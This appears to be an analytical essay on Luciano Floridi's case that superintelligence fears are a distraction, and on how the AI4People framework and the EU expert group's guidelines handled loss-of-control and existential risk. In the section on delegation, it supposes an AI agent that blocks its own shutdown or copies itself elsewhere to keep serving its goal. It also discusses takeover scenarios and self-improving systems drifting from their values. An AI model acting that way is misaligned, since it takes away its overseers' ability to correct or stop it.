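# Luciano Floridi's AI governance work and how it frames risk: AI4People, the EU expert group and The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

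## Floridi's argument that superintelligence is a distraction

Since the mid-2010s, the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi has argued that fear of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at almost all intellectual tasks, distracts people from the harm they already do with digital technology. Floridi founded the philosophy of information, which studies the nature of information and how living with digital technologies changes people's view of themselves. He was a professor at Oxford, where he directed the Digital Ethics Lab. He now directs the Digital Ethics Center at Yale and is also a professor at Bologna.

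Over the same years, Floridi chaired the committee behind the AI4People framework (2018), sat on the European Commission's expert group that wrote the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (2019), and published *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). None of these three texts on governing AI contains much about existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) or about loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Floridi's argument that superintelligence is a distraction may explain why.

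### Two churches

Floridi was responding to a worry that the British mathematician Irving John Good raised in the 1960s. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that beat people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. By 2015, Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had all publicly voiced some version of this fear. Floridi quotes all three in his 2016 Aeon essay, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, and compares the future of AI to a dark room, where people can panic about monsters or turn on the light and avoid bumping into the furniture.

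Floridi gave the fullest early version of his case a year earlier, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, a piece for a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association. It divides the debate into two "churches". Singularitarians hold three dogmas: that some form of superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by it, and that the present generation has a primary duty to prevent it or make it benign. AItheists reply that computers only manipulate symbols, so there is no such thing as AI and nothing to worry about. Floridi thinks both are wrong, which readers tend to miss. The philosopher John Searle, for example, reviewed one of Floridi's books and took him for a believer in true AI.

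Most of the piece criticizes the Singularitarians. Some of them argue that if a superintelligence appeared, humanity would be in deep trouble. Floridi agrees, but adds that the trouble would be deeper still if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. Others say only that a superintelligence *could* develop. Floridi distinguishes a real possibility, such as someone who already feels unwell being sick tomorrow, from a merely logical one, such as someone being a butterfly dreaming of being human. He puts superintelligence in the second category, which nobody should plan around. He faults a third group for jumping from real troubles, such as job losses and vulnerable computer systems, to machines with minds of their own without explaining how a program that parks a car would grow into one.

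When their other arguments fail, Floridi says, Singularitarians turn to mathematics. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors in computers doubles about every two years, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from such trends to predict that AI would escape human comprehension and control in 2045. Floridi answers that a curve can look exponential for a while and still be a sigmoid, which rises steeply and then levels off. He borrows a joke from The Economist about American turkeys, whose average weight grew from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to more than 30 and which, on present trends, would dwarf the planet within 6,000 years. The example shows that rapid growth may level off, but not at what point growth in computing will do so.

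Floridi makes a better objection in a Financial Times article, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (2016). He points out that Moore's law measures computing power, which is not intelligence. His robot vacuum cleaner, he argues, will clean ever better but will never book itself a holiday with his credit card. He writes that existing smart technologies are no more a step towards full AI than climbing to the top of a tree is a step towards the moon.

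Floridi writes that "True AI is not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible." He argues that nobody has any idea how to begin engineering it, partly because people understand so little about their own brains and intelligence. By 2022 he was objecting even to colleagues who said "not yet". He argued that if a Terminator were on its way, however slowly, everyone ought to panic immediately, so the right answer was that there was no reason to expect one at all. This large concession means his calm depends almost entirely on his estimate of plausibility, and very little on any view about how well people would cope.

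In the 2015 piece, Floridi also calls the worry "irresponsibly distracting", a preoccupation of rich, leisured societies that forget famine, poverty, terrorism and environmental disaster. Nine years later, in *Reflections on the future of artificial intelligence*, Vilaça, Karasinski and Candiotto (2024) asked him whether generative AI had changed anything. He said the problem had got worse, and pointed to the 800 million people without clean water as a real existential risk.

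### Agency without intelligence

Floridi disagrees with the AItheists because he takes the machines' success seriously. Computers do more and more things better than people, which he explains as agency without intelligence, meaning that AI acts successfully in the world without understanding anything. He likes to compare it with a dishwasher. A visitor who finds clean plates on the table can't tell whether Floridi or the machine washed them, but it would be silly to infer that the two work in the same way. In the interview with Vilaça and colleagues, he adds the example of a 5,000-piece jigsaw puzzle. A person looks at the picture and guesses that a blue piece is sea or sky. A machine could complete the same puzzle without knowing what it shows, by turning all the pieces face down and fitting them together by shape alone.

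In that interview Floridi also defines an agent as something that interacts with the world and changes it, learns from the results, and can alter its own rules in light of what it has learned. A river carves a valley but doesn't learn from doing so, so it doesn't meet the definition. A human being meets all three conditions and also has understanding. AI falls between the two, in a category that he thinks was empty until recently, because everything that succeeded at a task before (a sheepdog, a cat after a mouse) needed at least some intelligence to do it.

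Floridi attributes the frequent success of mindless systems partly to good algorithms and large amounts of data, but more to their surroundings. People have, in his word, "enveloped" the world in devices and data until it suits machines. Car makers, for example, build an artificial environment around each industrial robot in which it can hardly fail. A driverless car works because there are satellites and white lines on the road, and it would not work on an open track in a remote part of Brazil.

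For Floridi, this is where the danger lies. He imagines Rio de Janeiro rebuilding its streets to make driverless cars succeed. A man walking his dog and a child playing outside would still live there, but the planners would have started treating them as obstacles. The harm to these residents would come from other people's design choices, not from a machine's intentions. The same thought explains the pun in his 2015 title. HAL is the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but Floridi says the real problem is H.A.L., "Humanity At Large", which may misuse its technologies to the detriment of much of humanity and the planet.

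### How well the argument holds

Even if superintelligence is implausible, it could still happen, and the size of a harm matters as well as its likelihood. If the chance of extinction were one in a thousand, to take an illustrative figure, the expected loss among about eight billion people would be eight million lives, enough to justify paying some people to work on prevention. Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, compares Floridi with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did most to spread the worry, and finds that Bostrom considers a possibility enough to call for strategy, while Floridi requires plausibility first. Bostrom also holds that declining to offer probabilities only hides the uncertainty.

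Floridi's best reply is that the one-in-a-thousand probability is invented. Any invented probability can make a risk seem urgent if the catastrophe is large enough, and by that logic, he says, one should always carry a wooden stake in case of vampires. This seems right against someone who says only that superintelligence could happen. It is much less effective against someone who has evidence, and Bostrom had some, though it was unspectacular. As Simeone reports it, the field kept advancing, and money and reputation kept flowing into it. Simeone also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who recalled that Leo Szilárd invented the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours after Ernest Rutherford confidently asserted that extracting atomic energy would never be feasible. Floridi answers such stories by saying that people were wrong to think flying impossible, but nothing follows about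 the next thing they think impossible. That is fair, but the Rutherford story is meant to show that an expert's claim that something will never happen is worth little, not that superintelligence is coming, and Floridi's position depends on a claim almost that strong.

A week after the Financial Times article, The Next Web published a much ruder rebuttal, *Just because robots can’t enslave us today doesn’t mean A.I. will be* (2016). It made one good point, that Floridi had relied on a single silly answer from a chatbot in a Turing test contest, although the same program had scored 107 points out of 120. It then based its own forecast on Moore's law, the extrapolation in dispute.

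A deeper difficulty is that Floridi's reason for calling true AI implausible fits poorly with his own theory of agency. His reason is that people understand so little about brains, but his theory is that machines succeed by routes that have nothing to do with brains. If so, ignorance of the brain is little evidence of how far machines can go. Bostrom draws much the same lesson from chess, where people once supposed that a grandmaster-level program would need a high degree of general intelligence, and a special-purpose algorithm turned out to be enough. The two philosophers agree about what happened in chess but draw different, compatible conclusions. Floridi concludes that no mind is on its way, and Bostrom concludes that machines can reach such performance without warning.

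A lack of understanding doesn't keep a system under control either. An agent that fits Floridi's definition learns from the world and rewrites its own rules, so it may well do things its designers never wrote and don't want. One of his examples is Tay, the chatbot Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Users taught it to praise Hitler, and the company withdrew it after 16 hours. Floridi tells the story in *Should we be afraid of AI?* to show that Tay was no smarter than kitchen paper, soaking up whatever people poured on it. It was also a small loss of control, which ended because Microsoft could still shut Tay down. Whether people can always do that depends on what the system is able to do and what it has access to, and the lack of a mind doesn't determine either. Floridi partly concedes this when he tells Vilaça and colleagues that he watches his new self-steering car constantly because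 he doesn't believe there is any intelligence in it, "so this thing is dangerous".

Other writers have started from the same premise and ended up worried. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) adopts Floridi's term "artificial agency" and treats harmful and even unlawful acts by machines as something that can result from statistical decision-making. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) grants that AI agents are not known to have mental states, but still recommends against building fully autonomous ones. Bostrom's scenario needs a very capable system with goals unlike human ones and a practical reason to gather resources, but that system doesn't need a mind in Floridi's sense either.

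Floridi's strongest reply is probably his idea of the envelope, the environment people adapt so that machines can work in it. If machines succeed only inside an envelope, one that slipped out of control would soon reach environments nobody had prepared for it. This is a real constraint, and discussions of AI takeover often skip it. But Floridi also insists that people are extending the envelope to everything, and each extension widens the area in which a mindless system can act effectively.

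His other answer is that a system without understanding cannot be held responsible for what it does, so the people who designed, bought and deployed it must be. "The task can be delegated. The responsibility cannot", he says in *Luciano Floridi*, a September 2026 interview published by ISSNAF, a foundation for Italian scholars in North America. As a rule for assigning blame this is hard to fault, and it gives those people a motive to be careful, but it doesn't give them the ability to stop the system.

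The distraction charge could hold even if the risk were real. Simeone makes the best case for it, using the critic Rob Nixon's idea of "slow violence", harm that builds up gradually and out of sight. A machine takeover makes a more gripping story than a search engine that suggests prejudiced completions to people's queries, and the search engine's victims mostly go uncounted. So attention may well go to the more dramatic risk. Still, Floridi offers no evidence in his early articles that work on one problem has taken people or money from the other. Bostrom replies that a few extra people will hardly change the prospects for world peace, which many people already work on, but might change a great deal in a neglected field. Simeone also thinks Floridi's focus on beneficial uses could push preventive safety work aside.

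### His statements in 2025 and 2026

None of this has changed Floridi's view. When chatbots took off, Floridi (2023) wrote that large language models neither reason nor understand and are not a step towards any science-fiction AI. His 2025 book *La differenza fondamentale* developed his idea of agency without intelligence into a full theory. In its Spanish translation, *Esto no es inteligencia*, Floridi (2026) describes a vicious circle in which a speculative bubble around AI and tales of apocalyptic ultraintelligence feed each other, and he leaves hypothetical scenarios to futurologists, "our new astrologers". In the September 2026 interview with ISSNAF, he says that he made the argument in a February 2020 column and has not changed his mind. He also says that enthusiasts and catastrophists only look like opponents, because both assume that AI is an intelligence on its way to surpassing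 humans.

The same month, Fontevecchia (2026), in *Luciano Floridi*, an interview for the Argentine newspaper Perfil, quoted him arguing against trying to slow AI down and saying that people should introduce it intelligently and critically. In November, in Italpress' *IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati”* (2026), he allowed for a "good fear" of an extremely powerful tool, and said the real fears were who controls what, data and the environmental impact. On 3 December he was blunter, calling the theory of an AI apocalypse the sum of disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed (Garcia, 2026, *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda*). He had made the accusation before, citing Musk, who signed a public letter calling for a halt to AI development and soon afterwards began buying the technology for an AI company of his own. That may be a good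 reason to distrust Musk, but it has no bearing on whether the risk is real. Academics now examine the question without selling anything; Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, review the tacit assumptions behind existential-risk claims.

Floridi now credits machines with more ability than he did in 2015, when he called them "no cleverer than a toaster", though good at chess and at predicting what people would buy. In 2026 he tells ISSNAF that they translate, diagnose, check legal documents and do advanced maths, and that the new development is their reach into tasks that until recently needed a mind. He goes further in the preface to his book, where he writes that human ingenuity is the only limit on the agency of these machines and that its arrival is as momentous as the creation of new intelligent beings would be. He also argues in the book that such agency is intrinsically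 fallible. This account no longer includes his image of a tree that stops well short of the moon. He now describes agents of enormous and growing power that understand nothing and will sometimes fail, but he still treats the fear of losing control of them as science fiction.

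## How the AI4People framework sorts risks

In February 2018, Atomium-EISMD, a Brussels institute that brings together universities, media, businesses and governments, launched AI4People, a forum on the social impact of AI. Floridi chaired its scientific committee. That November, *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) set out the opportunities and risks of AI, five ethical principles and 20 recommendations for Europe.

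The paper has 13 authors: Floridi, the other 11 committee members, and Josh Cowls, an Oxford researcher who served as the committee's rapporteur. Half of the 12 members worked in law or ethics. The others included several AI researchers and an official of Digital Europe, a trade association for technology companies. The forum around the committee was broader and more commercial; Atomium-EISMD lists the forum's founding members as Audi, Elsevier, Facebook, Fujitsu, Google, Intesa Sanpaolo, Johnson & Johnson and Microsoft.

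The way the AI4People framework sorts risks is probably closer to Floridi's own thinking than its recommendations are. Cowls and Floridi (2018) had already presented the same scheme of opportunities, risks and principles that June, in *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*. A footnote in AI4People (2019), the white-paper version of the committee's report, refers readers to that earlier text for the same analysis. The paper, which has 13 authors, describes only its recommendations as developed by the whole committee.

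### Four opportunities and their risks

The scheme starts from what AI could do for people and pairs each benefit with a way of losing something.

| Question | Opportunity | Paired risk | What the risk looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can we become? | Self-realisation | Devaluing human abilities | Skills lose their value faster than workers can adapt, and doctors or pilots lose skills they would need if the AI failed |
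| What can we do? | Greater human agency | Removing human responsibility | People treat a decision about parole or credit as the output of a black box that nobody can answer for |
| What can we achieve? | Greater capabilities for society | Reducing human control | People delegate important decisions and can no longer monitor the systems or correct their errors |
| How can we interact? | Social cohesion | Eroding self-determination | Constant nudging changes people's behaviour to suit the machines' routines |

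The last risk is that people end up adapting to the environment that automation needs, a more general form of Floridi's worry about Rio de Janeiro.

The third risk is the closest the paper comes to loss of control. Floridi and colleagues distinguish being "in the loop", where a person takes part in the process, from being "on the loop", where a person at least supervises it. As people delegate more, they may stop doing either, and then find it harder to prevent or repair harm. The authors add that such harms may accumulate and become entrenched. This is a serious account of how a society could gradually lose control of its machines by giving too much of it away, and it doesn't depend on superintelligence.

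AI4People also discusses control under responsibility, where it warns of a "black box" mentality that treats AI systems as beyond human understanding and therefore beyond control. The danger here is the attitude, because people who believe they can't control a system will stop holding anyone responsible for it. That does happen, but the people who run some systems may really be unable to understand them, and in those cases the attitude would be accurate.

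Because the scheme pairs each risk with a benefit, it suits harms that come from taking a useful thing too far better than it suits catastrophes. Human extinction doesn't correspond to any particular opportunity in the table, although reduced control could lead to it.

### Underuse, overuse and misuse

In each of the four pairs, AI can be overused, misused or underused. Overuse is inadvertent, while misuse is wilful. The authors trace both to causes such as misaligned incentives, greed, geopolitical rivalry and malicious intent, and their examples range from email scams to cyber-warfare. Underuse means using AI less than its potential would justify, for what they broadly call the wrong reasons.

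Underuse counts as a risk because it has an opportunity cost, the benefits people forgo. If a health scare led hospitals to reject a diagnostic system that worked, for instance, some patients would die of illnesses it would have caught. The AI4People paper lists fear, ignorance, misplaced concerns and excessive reaction as causes, which could lead to heavy-handed regulation, too little investment or a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. The comparison assumes, without argument, that the backlash against the crops was largely a mistake. The general point is still sound, since refusing a good technology can hurt people as much as adopting a bad one.

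By including underuse, the framework treats fear of AI as a cause of harm. This fits Floridi's argument that superintelligence is a distraction, although the paper never refers to superintelligence. The framework also has no term for holding back on AI for good reasons, only "underuse" for holding back for bad ones, and the authors explicitly treat "use" as synonymous with good innovation.

The scheme also doesn't rank risks. The authors give no probabilities and no scale of severity, so a delay in adopting a useful tool and a disaster that kills millions are both treated as risks to trade off. The difference matters because a society can usually make up for a delay later. When discussing the benefits of an ethical approach, the authors write that the public will accept AI only if its risks seem possible to prevent, minimise, or protect against through insurance or redress. This works for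 a faulty credit score or a car crash, but insurance and redress are impossible after an extinction.

Serious damage that nobody intended has to be classed as overuse, which the authors later equate with accidental harm. The label implies that the remedy is to use the system less. That is reasonable for most of their examples, but a sufficiently dangerous system might cause serious damage the first time it runs.

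### From 47 principles to five

The paper bases its principles on six existing documents: the Asilomar AI Principles, from a conference of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with existential risk; the Montreal Declaration; the engineering association IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*; a statement by the European Commission's ethics advisers; a report by a House of Lords committee; and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include large technology companies. Floridi and Cowls (2019) explain in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* that these documents were chosen because each was recent, dealt with AI's impact on society as a whole, and came from a reputable organisation of at least national scope.

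After leaving out some items about research practice and the Partnership's internal aims, Floridi and his colleagues had 47 principles, 18 of them from Asilomar. They compared these with the four principles commonly used in bioethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. Medicine seemed a natural model to them because it also deals with new kinds of agents and new kinds of people affected by them.

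The fit was good but incomplete. It is usually clear in medicine who is the doctor and who is the patient, but whether "we" are the doctor or the patient of AI depends on who "we" are, because a small fraction of humanity designs systems that change the lives of almost everyone else. The authors found that all six documents call in some form for understanding AI's decisions and holding someone to account for them. They made this a fifth principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how does it work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?). The other four principles depend on it. For example, a patient can't meaningfully agree to let a machine choose a treatment without some idea of how it would choose.

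Floridi and colleagues conclude that the five principles "capture the meaning of each of the 47 principles". The five plausibly work as categories, since almost any warning about AI can go under "do no harm", but sorting a principle into a category may not preserve its meaning. The Asilomar document is a good test of this because it covers advanced AI more fully than the other documents do.

### What became of the Asilomar warnings

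The last five of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are headed "Longer-term Issues". One of them, "Capability Caution", says that "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". According to the others, advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life, efforts against catastrophic and existential risks should be in proportion to their expected impact, AI systems that improve or copy themselves must be strictly controlled, and superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

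The AI4People paper's heading on non-maleficence lists "capability caution" next to privacy and security. But the text beneath omits the word "assumptions" and describes a need for "caution" around "upper limits on future AI capabilities". The original is a warning about forecasts, against being confident that AI will stop short of some level. The paraphrase sounds like a warning about very capable machines, or perhaps about where to set a limit. The change matters because Floridi himself makes the kind of strong assumption that the original cautions against. When Floridi and Cowls reworked the passage in 2019, they kept the phrase in the heading and dropped the explanation.

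Recursive self-improvement, the mechanism behind Good's intelligence explosion, also appears under non-maleficence. The authors cite it, along with an AI arms race, as an example of the *misuse* of AI. They define misuse as wilful, which fits poorly with an AI system that rewrites itself beyond its makers' control. They seem to notice the difficulty, since they go on to ask whether people should be guarding against Frankenstein or his monster. They answer that people need not choose, because the point is to prevent harm, whether from human intent or from "the unpredicted behaviour of machines", so the framework does allow for harm that nobody intended.

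The paper doesn't discuss Asilomar's principle on catastrophic and existential risks. It mentions the principle on superintelligence only by its title, "Common Good", which it quotes as Asilomar's version of beneficence. It doesn't say that the principle was a condition on building superintelligence.

The method explains much of this. The authors were looking for what six documents had in common, and any search for overlap gives less weight to points found mainly in one document. The long-term warnings came mostly from one of the six, while five listed privacy as a principle. Ignorance of that one document can't be the explanation, because Francesca Rossi, one of the 13 authors, had been at the Asilomar conference and praised its mix of disciplines in an interview with Conn (2017), *Francesca Rossi Interview*.

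### What the recommendations cover

The 20 recommendations come in four groups: three things to assess, eight to develop, six to fund and three to support. They include an ombudsperson for AI, lightly regulated test zones and ethics courses for engineers. None mentions recursive self-improvement, limits on capabilities or existential risk, though at least three would have some bearing on those risks.

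Under Recommendation 2, governments, industry and civil society would work out together which tasks and decisions people should not delegate to AI. This is the closest thing to a prohibition in the paper. A society could use it, for example, to keep AI away from nuclear weapons or from training its own successors. But because the restriction would apply to tasks, a general-purpose system might still do harm while working on a permitted one.

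In Recommendation 6, the authors propose audits to find unwanted consequences, such as unfair bias, and a "solidarity mechanism" for severe risks in sectors that rely heavily on AI. They suggest developing the mechanism with insurers, which points to sharing losses after the event, although they add that measures "upstream" could reduce the risks beforehand. They observe that society has sometimes taken a couple of decades to catch up with a technology. They hope that involving users and governments early will shorten the lag, but they don't discuss what would happen if the technology had irreversible effects in the meantime.

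Recommendation 9 goes furthest, calling for a new EU agency to evaluate and supervise AI scientifically, perhaps along the lines of the European Medicines Agency, with monitoring after release like the system for drugs. The proposal was bold for a forum whose launch announcement, Atomium-EISMD's *AI4People, Europe's first global forum on AI ethics*, had said it did not aim to define new regulations. An agency that examined AI systems before release could look for dangerous abilities as well as bias. But the remit covers "AI products, software, systems or services", and the comparison with medicines suggests a focus on what companies bring to market, which could miss a powerful model that a company uses internally long before it has anything to sell.

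A government worried about loss of control could therefore build on these proposals, but it would have to bring the worry itself.

### Deciding to delegate

The paper's main idea about control, which Floridi and colleagues call a "decide-to-delegate" model, comes under autonomy. People choose which decisions to make themselves and which to leave to machines, and they can always change their minds. The paper's example is a pilot who turns off the autopilot and takes over the plane. Floridi and colleagues accept that efficacy may sometimes outweigh "the loss of control over decision-making", so they use the phrase for a loss that people knowingly accept.

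The paper covers some of the ways that taking control back can go wrong. The pilot may have forgotten how to fly, which is the loss of skills in the table above, or nobody may be watching closely enough to see that something needs correcting. Both problems lie with the people involved, and better training or supervision would help.

The authors don't consider a system that works against the person trying to override it. An autopilot does nothing to stay switched on. But suppose a company gives an AI agent control of the servers and tells it to keep a website running. Shutting down the agent would put that goal at risk, so an agent good enough at planning might block the command or copy itself elsewhere. Like the system in Bostrom's scenario, it wouldn't need a mind to do this.

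The authors require machine autonomy to be restricted and "intrinsically reversible", a demanding standard that the agent in the example would plainly fail. But they also write that delegation should stay overridable "in principle", and they don't recommend testing whether people can override a given system in practice. They seem to assume that people can, and their favourite image for AI, a reservoir of "smart agency" on tap, also implies that it is easy to turn off.

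### How much of this was Floridi's doing

That image comes from Floridi's theory of agency without intelligence. Floridi and Cowls use it again in 2019, just after repeating the comparison with a dishwasher. Together with the June 2018 paper, it is good evidence that his thinking shaped the framework's categories, but much weaker evidence about what the framework leaves out. A consensus paper contains what its authors agreed to publish, and readers can't tell from an omission who, if anyone, wanted to raise the subject or who objected. The recommendations, where the Asilomar warnings finally disappear, were also the committee's joint work.

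Groups that Floridi didn't chair left out much the same things. Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 sets of guidelines, including AI4People's, and reported that they did not discuss artificial general intelligence. The Asilomar Principles, which were in the sample, are an exception, but the finding describes the general pattern. AI4People covered 14 of the 22 issues that Hagendorff tracked, and only one document covered more, so a narrow scope doesn't explain its omission.

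Hagendorff suggests two reasons why most guidelines leave out general intelligence. One is that people with a background in computer science wrote them, and "real" experts tend to find the idea absurd. The other is that the technology was "purely speculative". The first doesn't fit a committee chaired by a philosopher and with so many lawyers and ethicists. The second fits better, and many people in 2018 would have agreed with it whether or not they had read Floridi. The committee was also writing for European policymakers, who could more easily set up a complaints procedure than prepare for an intelligence explosion.

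Commercial interest is another possible explanation. Companies that sell AI have reason to like a framework that treats underuse as a risk. Several of them helped found the forum, and Floridi and Cowls disclose that Facebook and Google supported Floridi's work. The white paper states that its authors alone are responsible for its contents, and a commercial motive does not prove that any sponsor influenced them. Floridi's views probably affected how the paper describes risk, but a committee with another chair that had the same audience and looked for common ground in the same six documents might well have said just as little about catastrophe.

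AI4People published a report on AI governance in 2019 and frameworks for seven industries in 2020. The AI4People Institute later returned to company practice in *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI*. The five principles had more influence through the European Commission's expert group, which adopted most of them in its own guidelines.

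## How the EU expert group reduced long-term risk to a short passage

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, five months before the AI4People paper came out. It asked the group to write ethics guidelines for the people who build and use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for governments. Floridi was one of the group's 52 members. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, three from trade associations, ten from consumer and civil rights organisations, and only four experts in ethics. Their article first appeared in German on the news site Netzpolitik, and AlgorithmWatch, which scrutinises automated decision-making, published it in English.

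Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, explains how it worked in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The members had to adopt their documents by consensus and could vote only if that failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. They had nine months to write the guidelines, met nine times, and all signed. Smuha says the consensus rule prevented any stakeholder group from imposing its views on the others. The rule also let a few determined members hold up the whole text, especially with so little time.

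### From five principles to four

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence released the first public version of its guidelines, *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), on 18 December, about a month after the AI4People paper came out. The group adopted all five AI4People principles and wrote that the project had "proposed and justified" them. It also credited the paper with the word "explicability" and with the idea that AI should be environmentally friendly, which the group took to require more than sustainability.

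Four of the paper's 13 authors were in the group: Floridi, the roboticist Raja Chatila, the AI researcher Francesca Rossi, and Virginia Dignum, who works on the ethics of AI. They were a small share of its 52 members, but they brought a finished list to a group that had six months to produce a draft. The group had other influences too. Smuha names a statement by the Commission's own ethics advisers as its first theoretical input, though that statement was also one of the six documents that AI4People had merged. Some members took long-term risk seriously, including the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

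The group presented the final Guidelines on 8 April 2019, with four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It had dropped beneficence, which Smuha lists among the points the members disputed most. Beneficence was also the principle closest to AI4People's approach of starting with the opportunities and counting underuse as a risk, so Floridi and his co-authors clearly couldn't write their whole framework into the Guidelines.

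### The seven requirements

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the official page for the final text, sums up seven requirements that put the principles into practice. Each covers a fairly familiar kind of harm:

- Human agency and oversight: systems that manipulate people or make decisions without supervision.
- Technical robustness and safety: hacking, malfunctions and unreliable results.
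- Privacy and data governance: misuse of personal data.
- Transparency: decisions that nobody can trace or explain, and machines that pass for people.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: bias, and products that some people can't use.
- Societal and environmental well-being: damage to the environment and to society.
- Accountability: harm that nobody answers for and that leaves the victims without redress.

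The requirements for oversight and safety come closest to addressing loss of control. For oversight, a person should be in the loop, on the loop or in command, much as in AI4People. For safety, a system needs a fallback plan in case something goes wrong. These demands are sensible, but the group wrote them for a company checking its own product against a list of questions. A company can answer that it has a stop button without asking whether the system might act to keep people from using it.

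The draft had gone a little further in a requirement called "Governance of AI Autonomy". The members wrote that the more autonomy people give a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs, and that it must keep behaving as intended "when feedback signals become sparser". For example, an AI agent that works well when somebody checks every step should still work well when somebody checks one step in a hundred. Ensuring this is a real problem in controlling capable systems, and it doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence.

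The well-being requirement says that AI should benefit "all human beings, including future generations". This is broad enough to cover existential risk, since extinction would leave no future generations to benefit. In its summary, however, the Commission concludes from this only that AI systems should be sustainable and environmentally friendly.

### Two versions of "Potential longer-term concerns"

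The group dealt with more distant dangers separately, in a list of "critical concerns" about AI. In the draft, the last item on that list was a subsection called "Potential longer-term concerns". The group kept the title in the final text but changed nearly every line of the passage.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A notice that the members disagree, and a request for the public's views | No notice |
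| Current AI | Domain-specific, with human experts needed to specify its targets | The same |
| Standing of the concerns | People can identify them, though they are speculative by nature | People can hypothesise them |
| Probability and harm | Probability perhaps very low, harm in some cases very high | High impact, uncertain development |
| Examples | Artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improving general AI, all in the main text, with a footnote explaining each | One footnote, which adds superintelligence, explains none of the examples and records that many find them "unrealistic" |
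| Response | Keep the concerns in mind and invest resources in reducing uncertainty about them | Keep the concerns in mind and assess them regularly |

The only line that the group left almost unchanged is now the most outdated. It describes AI as domain-specific, but a single model now does many unrelated kinds of work.

The deleted explanations were short but fairly careful. On consciousness, the members wrote that machines with subjective experience might suffer in large numbers and might need rights, and that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan were already trying to build them. They defined a moral agent as a system that reaches its own normative judgements and acts on them. Such a system would make it harder to hold people responsible for the outcome.

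The third footnote was about losing control of a general AI that, as in Good's intelligence explosion, builds more powerful successors without supervision. The members warned that even if the designers had carefully given the first system human values, nothing would guarantee that those values survived the process. They added that this didn't apply to existing systems, or to ones that merely improve their internal models by learning from experience. AI4People had listed self-improvement under misuse, but the footnote describes a failure that could happen to well-meaning, careful designers. The failure doesn't depend on the machine understanding anything, so Floridi's theory of agency gives no reason to dismiss it.

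The passage's supporters probably made it easier to attack by grouping all three examples together. Someone who finds conscious machines absurd, as many people do, could reject the whole list without considering whether a self-improving system would keep its goals. The supporters had also conceded that all three "seem to belong to the very distant future".

The change in the recommended response matters more than the lost examples. The draft had an answer to Floridi's complaint about invented probabilities. It offered no number and said that science cannot compute the probability of "black swans", events so rare that perhaps nobody has ever observed one. It concluded that Europe should put resources into finding out more. The final version replaces the call for resources with regular assessments, which have no budget, no timetable and nobody in charge.

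### Who wanted it shortened

Klöver and Fanta report that Dignum and Floridi had threatened to withdraw from the group if the concerns stayed in the document. This is the most direct evidence that Floridi himself helped bring about the cut, but it is weak. The journalists interviewed Metzinger and other members, but don't say which of them described the threat. Metzinger, whom they quote most, had helped write the passage and lost the argument over it. The journalists note that the head of the trade association DigitalEurope declined to comment on a different accusation, but they print no reply from Dignum or Floridi about the threat.

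They also get the result wrong. The section on long-term risks kept its title and a paragraph in the main text, but they write that it "disappeared completely", leaving only a hint in a footnote. Any reader can check this, so the mistake is a reason to be careful with their claim about what happened in private.

The story is still plausible, because it fits Floridi's published views and a threat to leave would have mattered in a group that wanted every member to sign. If he did make the threat, it only partly worked, since both he and Dignum signed a text that still contained the concerns about long-term risk. The consensus rule gave Metzinger and his allies the same leverage, which may be why the text kept any of those concerns.

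Smuha confirms that the dispute was fierce but doesn't mention a threat. General AI and artificial moral agents caused more discussion than any other point, and the members were still debating them in the last hour of their last meeting. The public consultation drew comments on the draft from more than 500 people but didn't help. Smuha gives these two topics as the most blatant example of contradictory advice.

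Smuha adds that members' opinions on general AI often did not correspond to their stakeholder groups at all. As the coordinator, Smuha had some reason to make the process look fair. But Klöver and Fanta's report supports Smuha's point, since both people they name as opponents of the passage were academics.

Smuha's account also explains the odd final wording. Most members accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but they disagreed about whether general AI and moral agents were such risks. So they called for continued assessment in the main text and put the disagreement in the footnote.

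### Red lines and "ethics washing"

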